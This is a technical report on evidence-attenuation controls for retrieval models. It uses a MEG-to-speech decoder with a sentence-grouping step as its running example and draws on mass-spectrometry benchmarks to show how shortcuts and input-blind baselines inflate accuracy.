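# Evidence-attenuation controls: testing whether a retrieval model relies on the signal it is meant to use

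## What the control tests, and the example used throughout

An evidence-attenuation control is a test for retrieval models, which take an input such as a brain recording or a mass spectrum and pick the matching item from a list. The tester weakens the part of the input that identifies the correct item, in steps, without changing the model or the list. If accuracy falls towards chance as that part disappears, this suggests the model was relying on it. If accuracy holds up, something else was producing it. The tester can also apply the control to a single component of a system, by tracking how much the component improves results as the input is weakened. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a component of a model that matches magnetic brain recordings to speech, and is the example used throughout this report.

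### Queries, candidates and ranks

A retrieval model takes an input, called the query, and must choose from a fixed list, called the candidate pool. For example, a chemist may want to identify an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule broke into. For each spectrum, the public benchmark MassSpecGym supplies a pool of up to 256 molecules of roughly the right mass. The model gives every candidate a score. The correct candidate is the target, and its rank is its position when the candidates are sorted by score.

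*Separability Is Not Alignability* (2026), a study of this chemical task, defines the rank as 1 plus the number of candidates with strictly higher scores, so ties favour the target. This hardly matters in ordinary use, since no run in that study had ties on more than 4 of its 17,556 test spectra. It could matter a great deal when the input is degraded, because a model that gave every candidate the same score would always rank the target first. Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, avoid the problem by scoring ties at their expected value under a random order.

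The usual summary is Rank@1 (R@1), the share of queries for which the target comes first. More generally, for a set of queries $Q$ in which query $w$ has its target at rank $r(w)$,

$$\text{R@}K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{w \in Q} \mathbf{1}[r(w) \le K],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the target is among the top $K$ and 0 if it is not. The figure means little without the chance level, the R@1 of random ranking. For $N$ candidates shared by all queries this is $1/N$, so a pool of 1,464 gives 0.068%. In MassSpecGym each spectrum has its own list, some of them short, and the chance level is an average over lists. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, put it at 0.43%, slightly above 1/256. An R@1 of 30% on that benchmark is some seventy times chance.

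In learned retrieval, the model learns its matching rule from matched pairs of queries and candidates. A neural network called an encoder turns the query into an array of numbers, its embedding, and another encoder does the same for each candidate. The score measures how well the two embeddings agree, often by their inner product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. Contrastive training presents the matched pairs in batches and adjusts the encoders until each query's partner scores higher than the other candidates in the batch. This rewards any regularity that separates the partner from the rest, including ones the designers never thought of.

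### What a high R@1 leaves open

R@1 measures how often the model ranks the correct candidate first, but not how it identifies that candidate. The model may be using a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the correct candidate but is not the evidence the model should be using. Shortcuts can be predictive enough to account for a model's entire score.

*Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the running example) tested word retrieval from brain recordings by replacing every recording with Gaussian noise and leaving the rest of the dataset unchanged. The correct word was among the ten best-scored candidates 63.2% of the time with noise and 63.7% with real recordings, counting each word equally. Noise scored this well because the windows still revealed word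 duration. Existing systems cut a three-second window around each word and process consecutive windows together. Words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap, and the amount of overlap reveals how long each word took, even when the windows contain noise. When the researchers filled each window with only its word's duration, accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary was still 60.9%. With the same constant in every window, it was 21.6%, about chance level. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) had reported the same leak two months earlier in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, with 22.0% on synthetic signals and 22.3% on real ones.

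In chemistry, the candidate lists can reveal information about the correct answer. The full system of Xue and colleagues reaches an R@1 of 31.05%, while a model given only the candidates, without the spectrum, reaches 7.87%, about eighteen times chance. The researchers write that absolute accuracy "is not by itself evidence of MS/MS identification" (MS/MS is tandem mass spectrometry). Liu and colleagues examined 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark and found evaluation problems in at least 18. Some of the worst inflation of accuracy came from inconsistent notation. Chemists can write one molecule as several different text strings, and if the target follows one convention and the other candidates another, a model can pick out the target by its format alone. Such inconsistencies can raise accuracy close to 100%, in some cases without any spectrum as input.

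A cue can also be inside the recording. Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, match brain recordings to audio and find the right segment among 1,005 for 39.75% of queries. Before training, they removed the traces of eye movements and heartbeats, because both can vary with what a person is hearing and a decoder might use them to identify the speech. Replacing the recording with noise would not have revealed such a cue, because it would have removed the eye and heart signals along with the brain's. Accuracy would have dropped sharply, as it would for a decoder that used only brain signals.

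### From a switch to a series of steps

Replacing the input outright is an on/off test. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that success on a signal-blind input exposes a shortcut, whereas failure is only weak evidence that the model uses the brain signal, since the replacement may be unlike anything the model has encountered. Attenuation makes the replacement gradual. The tester keeps a fraction of the original input, called the retained fraction α, fills the rest with material unrelated to the target, and lowers α from 1 to 0 over several settings. This must weaken the target-specific evidence, meaning whatever in the input distinguishes the correct candidate from the others. The trained model, candidate pool and scoring rule stay fixed, so any change in accuracy comes from the input. Unlike the two endpoints alone, the resulting curve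 shows how accuracy behaves while the evidence is weak but still present. For a system with an added component, it also shows whether the component's contribution shrinks with the evidence or persists after the rest of the system stops working.

### The running example: from brain recording to speech

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Zhang and colleagues use MEG recordings of volunteers listening to speech. The task is to match three seconds of MEG to the three seconds of audio that the person was hearing. Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) established this form of the task in *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, where their model identified the correct segment among 1,594 for up to 44% of queries.

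The example uses two MEG datasets. Gwilliams contains 56.2 hours of recordings from 27 people listening to English stories, made with 208 sensors. MOUS contains 80.9 hours from 96 people listening to Dutch sentences and word lists, made with 272 sensors. Each query window runs from 0.35 seconds before a word's onset to 2.65 seconds after it, which includes a 150-millisecond shift to allow for the brain's delay in responding to sound. At 120 samples per second, every query has 360 time points, regardless of the length of the word or sentence.

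On the audio side, a speech model called wav2vec 2.0, already trained and never altered, turns each candidate $j$ into a matrix $y_j$ of 1,024 features by 360 time points. On the brain side, the encoder under training turns MEG window $w$ into a matrix $z_w$ of the same shape. The score is

$$\ell_{w,j} = \left\langle z_w, \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\| + \epsilon} \right\rangle,$$

the inner product of the brain matrix with the audio matrix after division by the latter's overall size ($\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Without the division, a candidate with large entries could win many queries on size alone. The brain matrix needs no such treatment for ranking, because its size stretches all of a query's scores equally and leaves their order intact.

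Training uses batches of 256 matched pairs. Exponentials make all the scores positive, and query $i$ then gives its own audio window the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_{i,i}}}{e^{\ell_{i,1}} + e^{\ell_{i,2}} + \dots + e^{\ell_{i,256}}}$$

of its total over the batch. Training minimises the average of $-\ln p_i$, which is lowest when that share is close to 1 for every query. All recordings of a given stretch of audio go into the same one of the training, validation and test sets, whoever was listening. The model therefore cannot recognise a passage in the test that it has already met through another listener.

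The Gwilliams test has 71,736 queries and 1,464 candidates, or 49 recordings per audio window. The best of three encoders ranks the target first for 44.4% of queries, averaged over three training runs, compared with 0.068% by chance. The model is frozen from this point, so its output is a fixed table with one row per query and one column per candidate. The entries are the base scores.

### Three sources of performance

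Zhang and colleagues identify three possible sources of a figure like 44.4%. One is structural shortcuts, which come from the way an experimenter packages the data. To show how large their effect can be, the researchers built a separate model that receives recordings of whole sentences, each with its natural length, and ranks possible next words or word pieces. Real MEG gave 90.6% and noise of the same length gave 66.3%, where random ranking gives 0.8%. The padding that brings recordings to a common size had revealed sentence length. With fixed three-second inputs, real MEG fell to 5.10% and noise to 1.53%. The paper describes 1.53% as near the random baseline of 0.05%. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the noise result is about thirty times the baseline. Because the model and task differ from those in the audio retrieval, these results support using fixed windows there but are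 little evidence of how free the audio retrieval is from such shortcuts.

The next source is evidence in the single window, meaning the brain's response during those three seconds to that piece of sound. The 44.4% should come from this evidence if the fixed windows and the split by content worked as intended. Even so, "brain evidence" is a broad term. When Semenkov and colleagues swapped out parts of the MEG in their own decoder, they found that 15 of 19 speech features contributed, with silence and loudness among the largest effects. The preprocessing steps that Zhang and colleagues list also don't include removing eye and heart signals.

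The remaining source is pooling across windows. A sentence yields about a dozen overlapping windows, and the base model treats each one independently. The researchers give two pieces of evidence that this wastes information. The first is that 95.7% of the model's errors select a candidate from the wrong sentence. This is weak evidence, because the 1,464 candidates come from 123 sentences, and a wrong candidate drawn at random would belong to another sentence about 99% of the time. The second, stronger piece of evidence is that R@1 in a single run rises from 44.1% to 87.9% when the ranking considers only candidates from the correct sentence, with the scores unchanged. Random choice among those candidates would give roughly 8%. The model is thus good at placing a window within its sentence but much worse at finding the sentence, and other windows from the same sentence could help it do that.

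### Group Context Bias, step by step

Group Context Bias (GCB) does this pooling. It works on the finished table of base scores and involves no training. Besides the scores, it needs two inputs: which query windows come from the same presentation of a sentence (a group), and which candidates belong to the same sentence. The experimenters know both because they played the audio. For each group, GCB does the following.

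1. For every window in the group, take the 128 highest-scoring candidates and drop those below the 95th percentile of that window's scores. With 1,464 candidates the percentile does the real cutting and leaves about 74.
2. Subtract the percentile value from each surviving score. What remains is the candidate's excess.
3. Collect the excesses from all windows of the group and sort them into one list per candidate sentence.
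4. For each sentence, average the three largest excesses in its list and divide by the square root of the number of candidates in the sentence. This gives the sentence's support.
5. Select the three sentences with the most support. Multiply the support of each by 0.7 and add the result, as a bonus, to the base score of every candidate in that sentence, for every window in the group.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{E}_G(s)$ for the list of excesses that group $G$ assigns to sentence $s$ and $|\mathcal{B}_s|$ for the number of candidates in the sentence,

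$$U_G(s) = \frac{\text{mean of the 3 largest values in } \mathcal{E}_G(s)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{B}_s|}}, \qquad \ell^{\,\text{GCB}}_{w,j} = \ell_{w,j} + 0.7\,U_G(s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the sentence of candidate $j$ and the bonus applies only if that sentence is among the selected three. The division in step 4 is there because a long sentence has more candidates, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

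An invented example shows the arithmetic. A group has two windows, both from sentence A, and the pool has three sentences. A and C have four candidates each, and B has nine. The second and third columns show the excesses after steps 1 and 2.

| Sentence | Excesses, window 1 | Excesses, window 2 | Mean of top three | Support | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 candidates) | 1.8, 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
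| B (9 candidates) | 2.0, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| C (4 candidates) | 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The target of window 1 is the A candidate with an excess of 1.8. On base scores it loses to the B candidate at 2.0. After the bonus it stands at 2.50 and the B candidate at 2.21, so window 1 is now right, thanks to the strong score for sentence A in window 2. (With only three sentences all of them get a bonus. In the Gwilliams pool at least 120 of the 123 get none.)

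Now suppose window 2 is instead an unrelated recording, with excesses of 3.0 on a B candidate and 0.3 on an A candidate. A's top three become 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3, and its bonus drops to about 0.39. B's top three become 3.0, 2.0 and 0.4, and its bonus rises to 0.42. Window 1 stays wrong, by a wider margin than before. The two versions use the same grouping and procedure and differ only in the evidence in window 2.

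GCB gives every candidate in a sentence the same bonus and removes none from the pool, so it can change only which sentence wins, not the order of candidates within a sentence. The procedure doesn't put different windows on a common scale, so a window with a large brain matrix, and hence widely spread scores, influences the group's choice more than one with a small matrix. Degrading the inputs may change that spread, and with it each window's influence.

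### The gain, and two explanations for it

With GCB, R@1 rises from 44.4% to 52.1% on Gwilliams (7.7 percentage points) and from 21.7% to 28.6% on MOUS (6.9 points), which has 825 candidates. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on the Gwilliams validation data and used them unchanged on MOUS, so tuning to MOUS cannot explain the gain there. The other two encoders also improve, by 8.7 and 6.6 points on Gwilliams and by 5.4 and 4.5 on MOUS. These are means over three training runs. For more detailed analyses, the researchers use one run with a base R@1 of 44.1%. The paper reports that run's gain as 8.0 points in one place and 8.6 in another.

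The size of the gain depends partly on the chosen multiplier. On the validation data, a multiplier of 0.7 adds 9.3 points, correcting 3,605 queries and turning 213 correct results wrong. A multiplier of 2.2 adds 15.3 points but turns 1,050 correct results wrong, because the sentence then overrules the single window more often. The researchers chose the more cautious value, 0.7.

Most of the queries that GCB corrects were near misses. GCB moves the target to the top for 38.4% of queries where the base model ranked it 2 to 5, but for only 0.7% of queries where the base model ranked it below 10. (Another table in the paper gives 9.3% and 0.2% for the same quantities, but those figures match a different experiment in the paper, and the raw counts agree with the higher figures.) This pattern is expected if GCB amplifies evidence already in the base scores, because a target with no support from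 its own window has little to amplify.

Another possible explanation is that the grouping itself helps. GCB uses information about which windows belong together and which candidates belong together, and the base model lacks both. Sentences differ in length, for example, and a procedure that handles them as blocks may come to favour some blocks regardless of brain activity. GCB needs the division in step 4 because, as the researchers found, sentence length inflates the result without it.

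They reply that the grouping cannot be acting as a hidden answer key, because the correct sentence would then always be among the three that GCB selects, and it is there for only 57.0% of queries. This rules out a grouping that fully gives away the answer, but not one that provides a partial cue. Three sentences drawn at random from 123 would include the correct one only about 2% of the time, so something is guiding the selection. It could be the MEG or a partial cue in the grouping, and neither the 57.0% nor the accuracy figures with and without GCB can show which. The attenuation control has to determine whether the gain comes from evidence in the brain recordings or from the sentence grouping.

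## Before degrading anything: state the claim, freeze the system, measure the input-blind baseline

### Which claim is under test

An attenuation control can test two different claims: that the base model uses the input, or that the gain from an added component depends on the input. If the first claim is true, weakening the evidence should lower R@1 to the level the system reaches with no input. If the second is true, it should reduce the gain to zero. The tester should write down the claim before running anything, because the same results can support one and refute the other.

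Suppose, for example, that the sentence grouping alone produced the 7.7-point gain from Group Context Bias (GCB) on Gwilliams, and would produce the same gain whatever the recordings contained. If noise replaced the recordings, base R@1 would fall from 44.4% to about 0.1%, and R@1 with GCB would fall from 52.1% to about 7.8%. A plot would show the full system's accuracy falling sharply as the recordings were degraded. Readers would have to subtract the base curve to see that the gain had not changed.

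The claim also needs to define the input, because queries usually come with metadata, some of which can narrow down the answer. Some versions of the MassSpecGym task, for example, supply the unknown molecule's chemical formula. Liu and colleagues took the candidates of roughly the right mass, deleted those with the wrong formula and picked one of the rest at random. This raised R@1 from 0.43% to 12.98% without using the spectrum. A tester who replaces the spectrum but leaves the formula in place may therefore find accuracy far above chance. Whether this counts against the model depends on whether the claim treats the formula as part of the input.

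### What stays fixed

Apart from the degraded input, everything should stay as it was in the ordinary test. For the running example, this means:

- The encoder's parameters. Each training run produces a different encoder, so the curve has to start from the R@1 of the run under test, not from the mean over runs.
- The candidate pool and the audio embeddings. A smaller pool would raise the chance level, and accuracy could then rise for reasons unrelated to the recordings.
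- The grouping of windows into sentences. GCB needs it, and the question is what the grouping contributes when the evidence is gone.
- The metadata and the preprocessing. The encoder receives the sensor positions and has a layer specific to each listener. The preprocessing scales the recordings using statistics from the training data, and recomputing these on degraded recordings could partly undo the degradation.
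- The settings of GCB. Zhang and colleagues chose them on intact validation data. If the tester retuned them at every step, the multiplier could shrink towards zero whenever GCB did damage, and the damage would not appear in the curve.

GCB always sets its cut-off at the 95th percentile of a window's scores, so the cut-off's value changes when the scores do.

Software settings belong on the list too. Liu and colleagues tested a chemical model that generates a molecule's structure from its spectrum. With the same trained parameters, it was right for 10.73% of spectra when it processed them one at a time and for 31.75% when it processed them in batches of 24. A coding error let the filler used to equalise spectrum sizes within a batch affect the results. (The researchers also suspect that test data had leaked into this model's training.) If someone had run the intact inputs in batches and the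 degraded ones singly, the change in batch size alone would have cut accuracy by about two thirds.

### Frozen and retrained models

Freezing the parameters makes the result specific to one model. If a frozen model loses its accuracy when the input changes, that accuracy depended on the original input in some way. If it keeps its accuracy, it doesn't need the input. Training a new model on degraded inputs instead shows what a model can learn from everything else in the dataset, such as the candidate lists or the lengths of the recordings. A high score then exposes a shortcut in the data, but doesn't show that the original model used it.

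Brain-decoding researchers have long used retrained models to estimate what a system can do without a meaningful signal. *Brain-to-text* (2015) describes a system that turns recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface into text. The researchers trained comparison models after shifting the training recordings by half their length and leaving the labels in place. These models showed how much accuracy comes from the system's dictionary and language model, which can produce plausible phrases on their own. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* (2024) makes a similar comparison with a model trained on recordings shuffled in time.

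Researchers have run both kinds of test on EEG-to-text models, which generate sentences from electrical recordings at the scalp. Jo, Yang and colleagues examined such models in *Are EEG-to-text models working?* (2024) and in a noise-based analysis in *Scientific Reports* (2026). *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on random noise instead of EEG gave identical performance. The evaluation supplied the correct preceding words at every step (teacher forcing), so a language model could guess the next word without using the EEG. Wang and colleagues measured how often one of these models produced a sentence closer in meaning to the correct one than to any of 23 random others. It did so 68.48% of the time with teacher forcing and 4.17% of the time, which is chance, without it.

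Wang and colleagues then ran the frozen version of the test, feeding noise to models already trained on EEG. They measured content recall, the share of a sentence's meaningful words that appear in the generated text. The older model produces the same sentence for every input, so it scores 2.04% with either EEG or noise. Their own system, SemKey, falls from 2.71% with EEG to 0.04% with noise, and they take this as proof that it depends strictly on the signal.

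The fall shows that SemKey's output depends on its input, but it overstates how much of the 2.71% required EEG. SemKey produces gibberish when given noise, whereas a single fixed sentence that also uses no EEG gets 2.04%. Compared with that sentence, EEG adds 0.67 points of content recall rather than 2.67. In general, a frozen model can score much lower on noise than is possible without the input, partly because noise may be unlike its training data. SemKey's retrieval score is better evidence that it uses EEG, because it picks the correct sentence from 24 in 16.24% of trials, and a fixed sentence cannot be expected to beat 4.17%.

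### How well a scorer can do without the input

The last point holds for any retrieval test that meets two conditions, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Take a shared pool of $N$ candidates and a scorer that receives nothing that varies with the target. The scorer may still prefer some candidates to others. Let $c_j$ be the probability that it ranks candidate $j$ first, and $t_j$ the share of queries whose target is $j$. Queries with target $j$ then succeed with probability $c_j$, so

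$$\mathbb{E}[\text{R@}1] = \sum_{j=1}^{N} t_j\, c_j.$$

If all candidates are targets equally often, every $t_j$ is $1/N$ and the sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j = \frac{1}{N},$$

since the probabilities $c_j$ add up to 1. The scorer's preferences make no difference. Even one that ranks the same candidate first for every query will be right for $1/N$ of them.

The two conditions are that all candidates are targets equally often and that no cue specific to the query remains. Without the former, the expected R@1 is

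$$\frac{1}{N} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(t_j - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(c_j - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

which exceeds chance if the scorer tends to prefer the more frequent targets. Its maximum is the largest $t_j$, which the scorer reaches by always choosing the most frequent target. In a pool of four where one candidate is the target of 40% of queries, this gives 40% instead of 25%.

Unequal frequencies are common in practice. *Separability Is Not Alignability* retrained JESTR, an existing chemical retrieval model, without its usual penalty on wrong candidates, then had it rank candidates without using the query's spectrum. The model did much better than random ranking, but 94% of its advantage came from 153 molecules that had at least 20 test spectra each and together supplied 39% of the test. Counting each molecule once, instead of each spectrum, reduced the advantage over random ranking by about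 four fifths.

### Cues that survive the replacement

If the scorer receives a cue that varies with the target, such as the length of the recording, it can adapt its choice to the cue. If all candidates are targets equally often and the cue has $V$ possible values, the scorer can make one best guess for each value. Each guess names a single candidate, which is the target of only $1/N$ of the queries, so R@1 cannot exceed $V/N$ on average.

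In the Gwilliams pool of 1,464 candidates, a cue that identified only the sentence would have 123 values and allow an R@1 of 8.4%. To reach the base model's 44.4% without using the recordings, a scorer would need a cue, or combination of cues, with at least 650 values. This rules out coarse cues, but a property as simple as sentence length can have that many values. At 120 samples per second, sentences lasting between one and ten seconds can have more than a thousand different lengths.

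Recording length was a cue to the sentence in the whole-sentence test by Zhang and colleagues, where noise reached 66.3% and real MEG reached 90.6%. The software padded the recordings and supplied a mask marking which time points were not padding, so noise of the same length came with the same mask. The mask reveals the sentence's duration, which correlates with its identity and so helps to predict the words.

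That test ranks next words rather than audio windows, which affects the comparison with fixed three-second inputs. The random baseline was 0.8% for variable-length inputs but only 0.05% for fixed ones, so the fixed version was also a harder task, and the loss of length information does not fully explain its lower scores. Noise still scored 1.53%, well above the baseline, which could be due to a remaining leak or to unequal word frequencies. A model that always ranked a common word first would beat the random baseline without using the input, so a fairer baseline would be the score of a model that always ranks the words by how common they are.

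### The noise check on the running example

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check of audio retrieval on Gwilliams. They replaced every test recording with Gaussian noise and kept the trained encoder, listener metadata, sensor positions, candidate pool and evaluation code the same. One version used standard Gaussian noise. The other gave the noise in each window the same mean and spread as the recording it replaced, which would preserve any cue in the signal's overall level. Chance performance is 0.068%.

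| Input | Base R@1 | R@1 with GCB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian noise | 0.079% | 0.063% |
| Noise with matched mean and spread | 0.054% | 0.060% |

All four figures are consistent with chance. Random ranking would get about 49 of the 71,736 queries right, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the queries are independent. The figures in the table correspond to between 39 and 57 correct queries.

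There are exactly 49 times as many queries as candidates, in the validation data too, as expected if there were 49 recordings and each covered every audio window. In that case all candidates are targets equally often, and knowing who was listening gives no information about the target. Any input-blind model would then score $1/N$ on average, by the derivation above, however it worked inside. The base model's result is therefore weak evidence about the encoder, but it is a useful check on the rest of the system. It suggests that no information about the target is reaching the scores through the metadata, the order of the candidates or an error in the code. Since the fixed windows also remove duration, the 44.4% has to come from something in the recordings, although that could still include traces of eye movements or heartbeats.

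The check is more informative with GCB because the grouping is itself a possible cue. If the queries include every window of a sentence, the number of windows in a group equals the number of candidates in the correct sentence. A scorer could match these counts and beat chance without any brain data. GCB isn't designed to do this, and the noise check gives no sign that it does so by accident. GCB changes R@1 by −0.016 points with one kind of noise and by +0.006 points with the other.

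The grouping could still contribute to the gain when the recordings are intact, because a cue can help much more in combination with evidence than alone. Knowing the correct sentence would raise an input-blind scorer by about 8 points, from 0.07% to 8.4%, but it adds almost 44 points to the real base model. A weaker cue in the grouping might likewise add nothing measurable to noise but several points to real scores. To detect this, the tester needs inputs that still contain some evidence, which is why the evidence is attenuated in steps.

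### Why separate candidate lists are different

The $1/N$ result assumes a shared pool. In MassSpecGym, each query has its own list containing the target and decoys from PubChem, a large public database of molecules. Someone has measured a spectrum for every target but not for most decoys. A scorer can therefore choose the candidate that looks most like a molecule chemists would have measured, without using the query's spectrum.

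A small example shows why this works only with separate lists. One query has the candidates A and x, with A as the target. Another has B and y, with B as the target. A scorer that ranks A and B above x and y gets both queries right without using either spectrum, although chance is 50%. If both queries instead share a pool of A and B, that ranking no longer helps, and the scorer is back at 50%. If the shared pool held all four molecules, the scorer could still rule out x and y, which are never targets, and get 50% where chance is 25%. A shared pool therefore removes this advantage only if every molecule in it is the target of the same number of queries.

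Liu and colleagues measured how much such preferences can achieve. The results below are for lists in which every candidate has the correct formula, so chance is higher than for the mass-based lists.

| Scorer | Receives the spectrum | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 3.06% |
| Number of atoms with a marked spatial arrangement | No | 4.88% |
| Text classifier, after correction of the notation | No | 8.20% |
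| PubChem's default order | No | 49.98% |
| Text classifier, original notation | No | 99.66% |
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa, original notation | Yes | 82.41% |
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa, after correction | Yes | 6.70% |
| MIST 4M-aug | Yes | 40.31% |

The text classifier is a language model for chemical notation that the researchers trained to distinguish targets from decoys by their text strings alone. It scores each candidate separately and picks the highest-scoring one. With the original notation it was almost always right, because the targets kept the formatting of their source databases while a single program had rewritten all the decoys. DreaMS + ChemBERTa, which matches spectra to the same kind of text string, evidently relied on the formatting too, even though it had the spectrum. Its R@1 fell from 82.41% to 6.70% once all molecules had the same format.

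With the notation corrected, the classifier still reached 8.20%, more than two and a half times the chance level of 3.06%. The remaining advantage comes from real differences between molecules that chemists have measured and molecules that are only listed in a database. Five models in the audit that do receive the spectrum, including DreaMS + ChemBERTa, score lower than the classifier, between 4.42% and 7.60%. Someone who compared them only with chance would conclude that they had learned something from the spectra. The better models score well above 8.20%, with MIST 4M-aug at 40.31%.

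PubChem's default order is a different kind of leak. The database tends to return well-known molecules first, and the targets are mostly well-known, so picking the first entry is right about half the time. Rewriting the text strings doesn't change the order. A tester should shuffle each list before scoring, particularly if the software breaks ties by list order, because a blanked-out spectrum could produce many ties and the model's apparent accuracy would then come from the order of the list.

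As a general safeguard, Liu and colleagues recommend replacing all spectra with a constant value and confirming that performance drops. Better decoys would address the cause. Liu and colleagues report that Gupta and Skinnider matched decoys to targets on chemical properties, which reduced a spectrum-blind model's accuracy from competitive to nearly random.

*Separability Is Not Alignability* explains why training can make a model rely on these differences. Suppose that the model learns to pick the target $m$ of a spectrum $s$ from among decoys. Let $p(m)$ be how often a molecule occurs as a target and $q(m)$ how often it occurs as a decoy. In an idealised version of this training, the best possible score is, apart from a term that is the same for all candidates,

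$$\log\frac{p(m)}{q(m)} + \log\frac{p(s \mid m)}{p(s)}.$$

The right-hand term measures how much better the molecule explains the spectrum than an average molecule would. The left-hand term doesn't involve the spectrum. It is large for molecules that are common as targets and rare as decoys, and training rewards the model for learning it. If the wrong answers in training are instead the targets of other spectra, $p$ and $q$ are equal and the left-hand term is zero.

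The researchers tested this on frozen models without feeding them any artificial spectrum. They ranked each candidate by its average score over all 194,119 training spectra, which reflects how highly the model tends to score that candidate whatever the spectrum. This avoids the risk that a blank or noisy input disrupts the encoder. They measured accuracy by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the target's rank. Random ranking gives an MRR of 0.024 on the mass-based lists. In the table, the blind score is the MRR of the ranking by average scores, and ChemBERTa and MoLFormer are two encoders for the candidate molecules.

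| Molecule encoder | Wrong answers in training | Full MRR | Blind score minus random | Full MRR minus blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBERTa | Other targets | 0.147 | −0.004 | 0.127 |
| ChemBERTa | Decoys | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| MoLFormer | Other targets | 0.227 | −0.006 | 0.209 |
| MoLFormer | Decoys | 0.303 | 0.144 | 0.135 |

Training on decoys raises the full MRR for both encoders but shrinks the part that depends on the spectrum. For MoLFormer, the full MRR rises from 0.227 to 0.303, while the part that depends on the spectrum falls from 0.209 to 0.135. The table also shows that a model need not use a shortcut present in the data. All four models are tested on the same lists, with the same differences between targets and decoys, but the two trained on other targets don't use those differences.

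The researchers also ran a version that averaged the spectrum embeddings but kept two measurement conditions for each spectrum, the charged form of the molecule and the energy of the collisions that broke it up. The models trained on other targets then scored slightly above random, by 0.009 and 0.015, instead of slightly below. The measurement conditions may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions also take the average in different places, but the result is a reason to replace the metadata as well as the signal.

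For a benchmark with separate lists, the tester has to measure the input-blind baseline, since $1/N$ may be far too low. An attenuation curve for the MoLFormer model trained on decoys should level off near its blind score of 0.168, not at 0.024, even if the degradation removes every trace of the spectrum.

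## Diluting the input with mismatched real inputs

One way to attenuate the evidence is to mix each query with a donor, a real input that belongs to a different target. In the running example, both are three-second MEG windows, so the mixture resembles an ordinary recording, with realistic frequencies and sensor correlations, but less of it comes from the sound the model has to find.

### The mixing formula

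Zhang and colleagues mix a query $x$ with a donor $\tilde{x}$ according to

$$x^{(\alpha)} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\tilde{x},$$

where α is the retained fraction, so at α = 0 only the donor is left. The formula applies separately to every sensor and time point.

The square roots keep the overall strength of the signal constant. If a sensor's trace has variance $\sigma_x^2$ in the query and $\sigma_{\tilde{x}}^2$ in the donor, and the correlation between the two is $\rho$, the variance of the mixture is

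$$\alpha\,\sigma_x^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\tilde{x}}^2 + 2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_{\tilde{x}}.$$

For uncorrelated traces, the last term is zero. If the two variances are also equal, the first two terms sum to that variance at every α. An ordinary weighted average, $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}$, would halve the variance at α = 0.5. Accuracy might then fall because the signal was unusually weak, and the tester could not distinguish this from the effect of losing evidence.

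Under these conditions, α is the share of the mixture's power that comes from the original query:

| α | Weight of query | Weight of donor | Query power divided by donor power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 1/3 |
| 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 1/9 |

These ratios describe whole windows, and much of a window may have nothing to do with speech. Suppose the response to the speech makes up 5% of a window's power. In the intact query, the ratio of response to everything else is 5 to 95. At α = 0.5 it is 2.5 to 97.5, or about half as large. So a power ratio of 1 in the table means that the evidence is about half as strong relative to the background as in the intact query, not that the two are equally strong.

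Both conditions can fail. Every window in the Gwilliams test starts 0.35 seconds before a word's onset, so any response common to all word onsets appears in both query and donor. At α = 0.5 the two copies add to a weight of 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.41, which makes the common response 41% larger than in a normal window. If the common response gives the traces a correlation of 0.2, the mixture's variance is 20% too high.

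If the query and donor have unequal variances, α doesn't give their true proportions in the mixture. A donor signal with twice the query's amplitude has four times its power, so at α = 0.5 the query supplies only a fifth of the mixture's power. Zhang and colleagues don't match each donor's strength to its query. Strong and weak donors may balance out over thousands of queries, but the fraction retained for an individual query can differ greatly from the nominal fraction. A tester can check for this by computing the variance of the mixtures at each setting.

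### Why shrinking the input is a poor substitute

Multiplying the query by smaller and smaller numbers would be simpler, but this weakens the evidence and the background together, so their ratio stays the same and no information is lost until the factor reaches zero.

In the running example, shrinking the brain embedding would shrink all of a query's scores by the same factor, leaving the ranking, and so R@1, unchanged. The same is true with Group Context Bias (GCB) if all windows in a group shrink by the same factor, because the cut-offs, excesses and bonuses shrink with them and the gain stays the same. Attenuating the embeddings this way would therefore produce a flat curve for any model.

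Reducing the amplitude of the recording itself is slightly different, because the encoder isn't linear, so a weaker input may produce an embedding that points in a different direction. Accuracy could then fall simply because the encoder handles faint signals badly.

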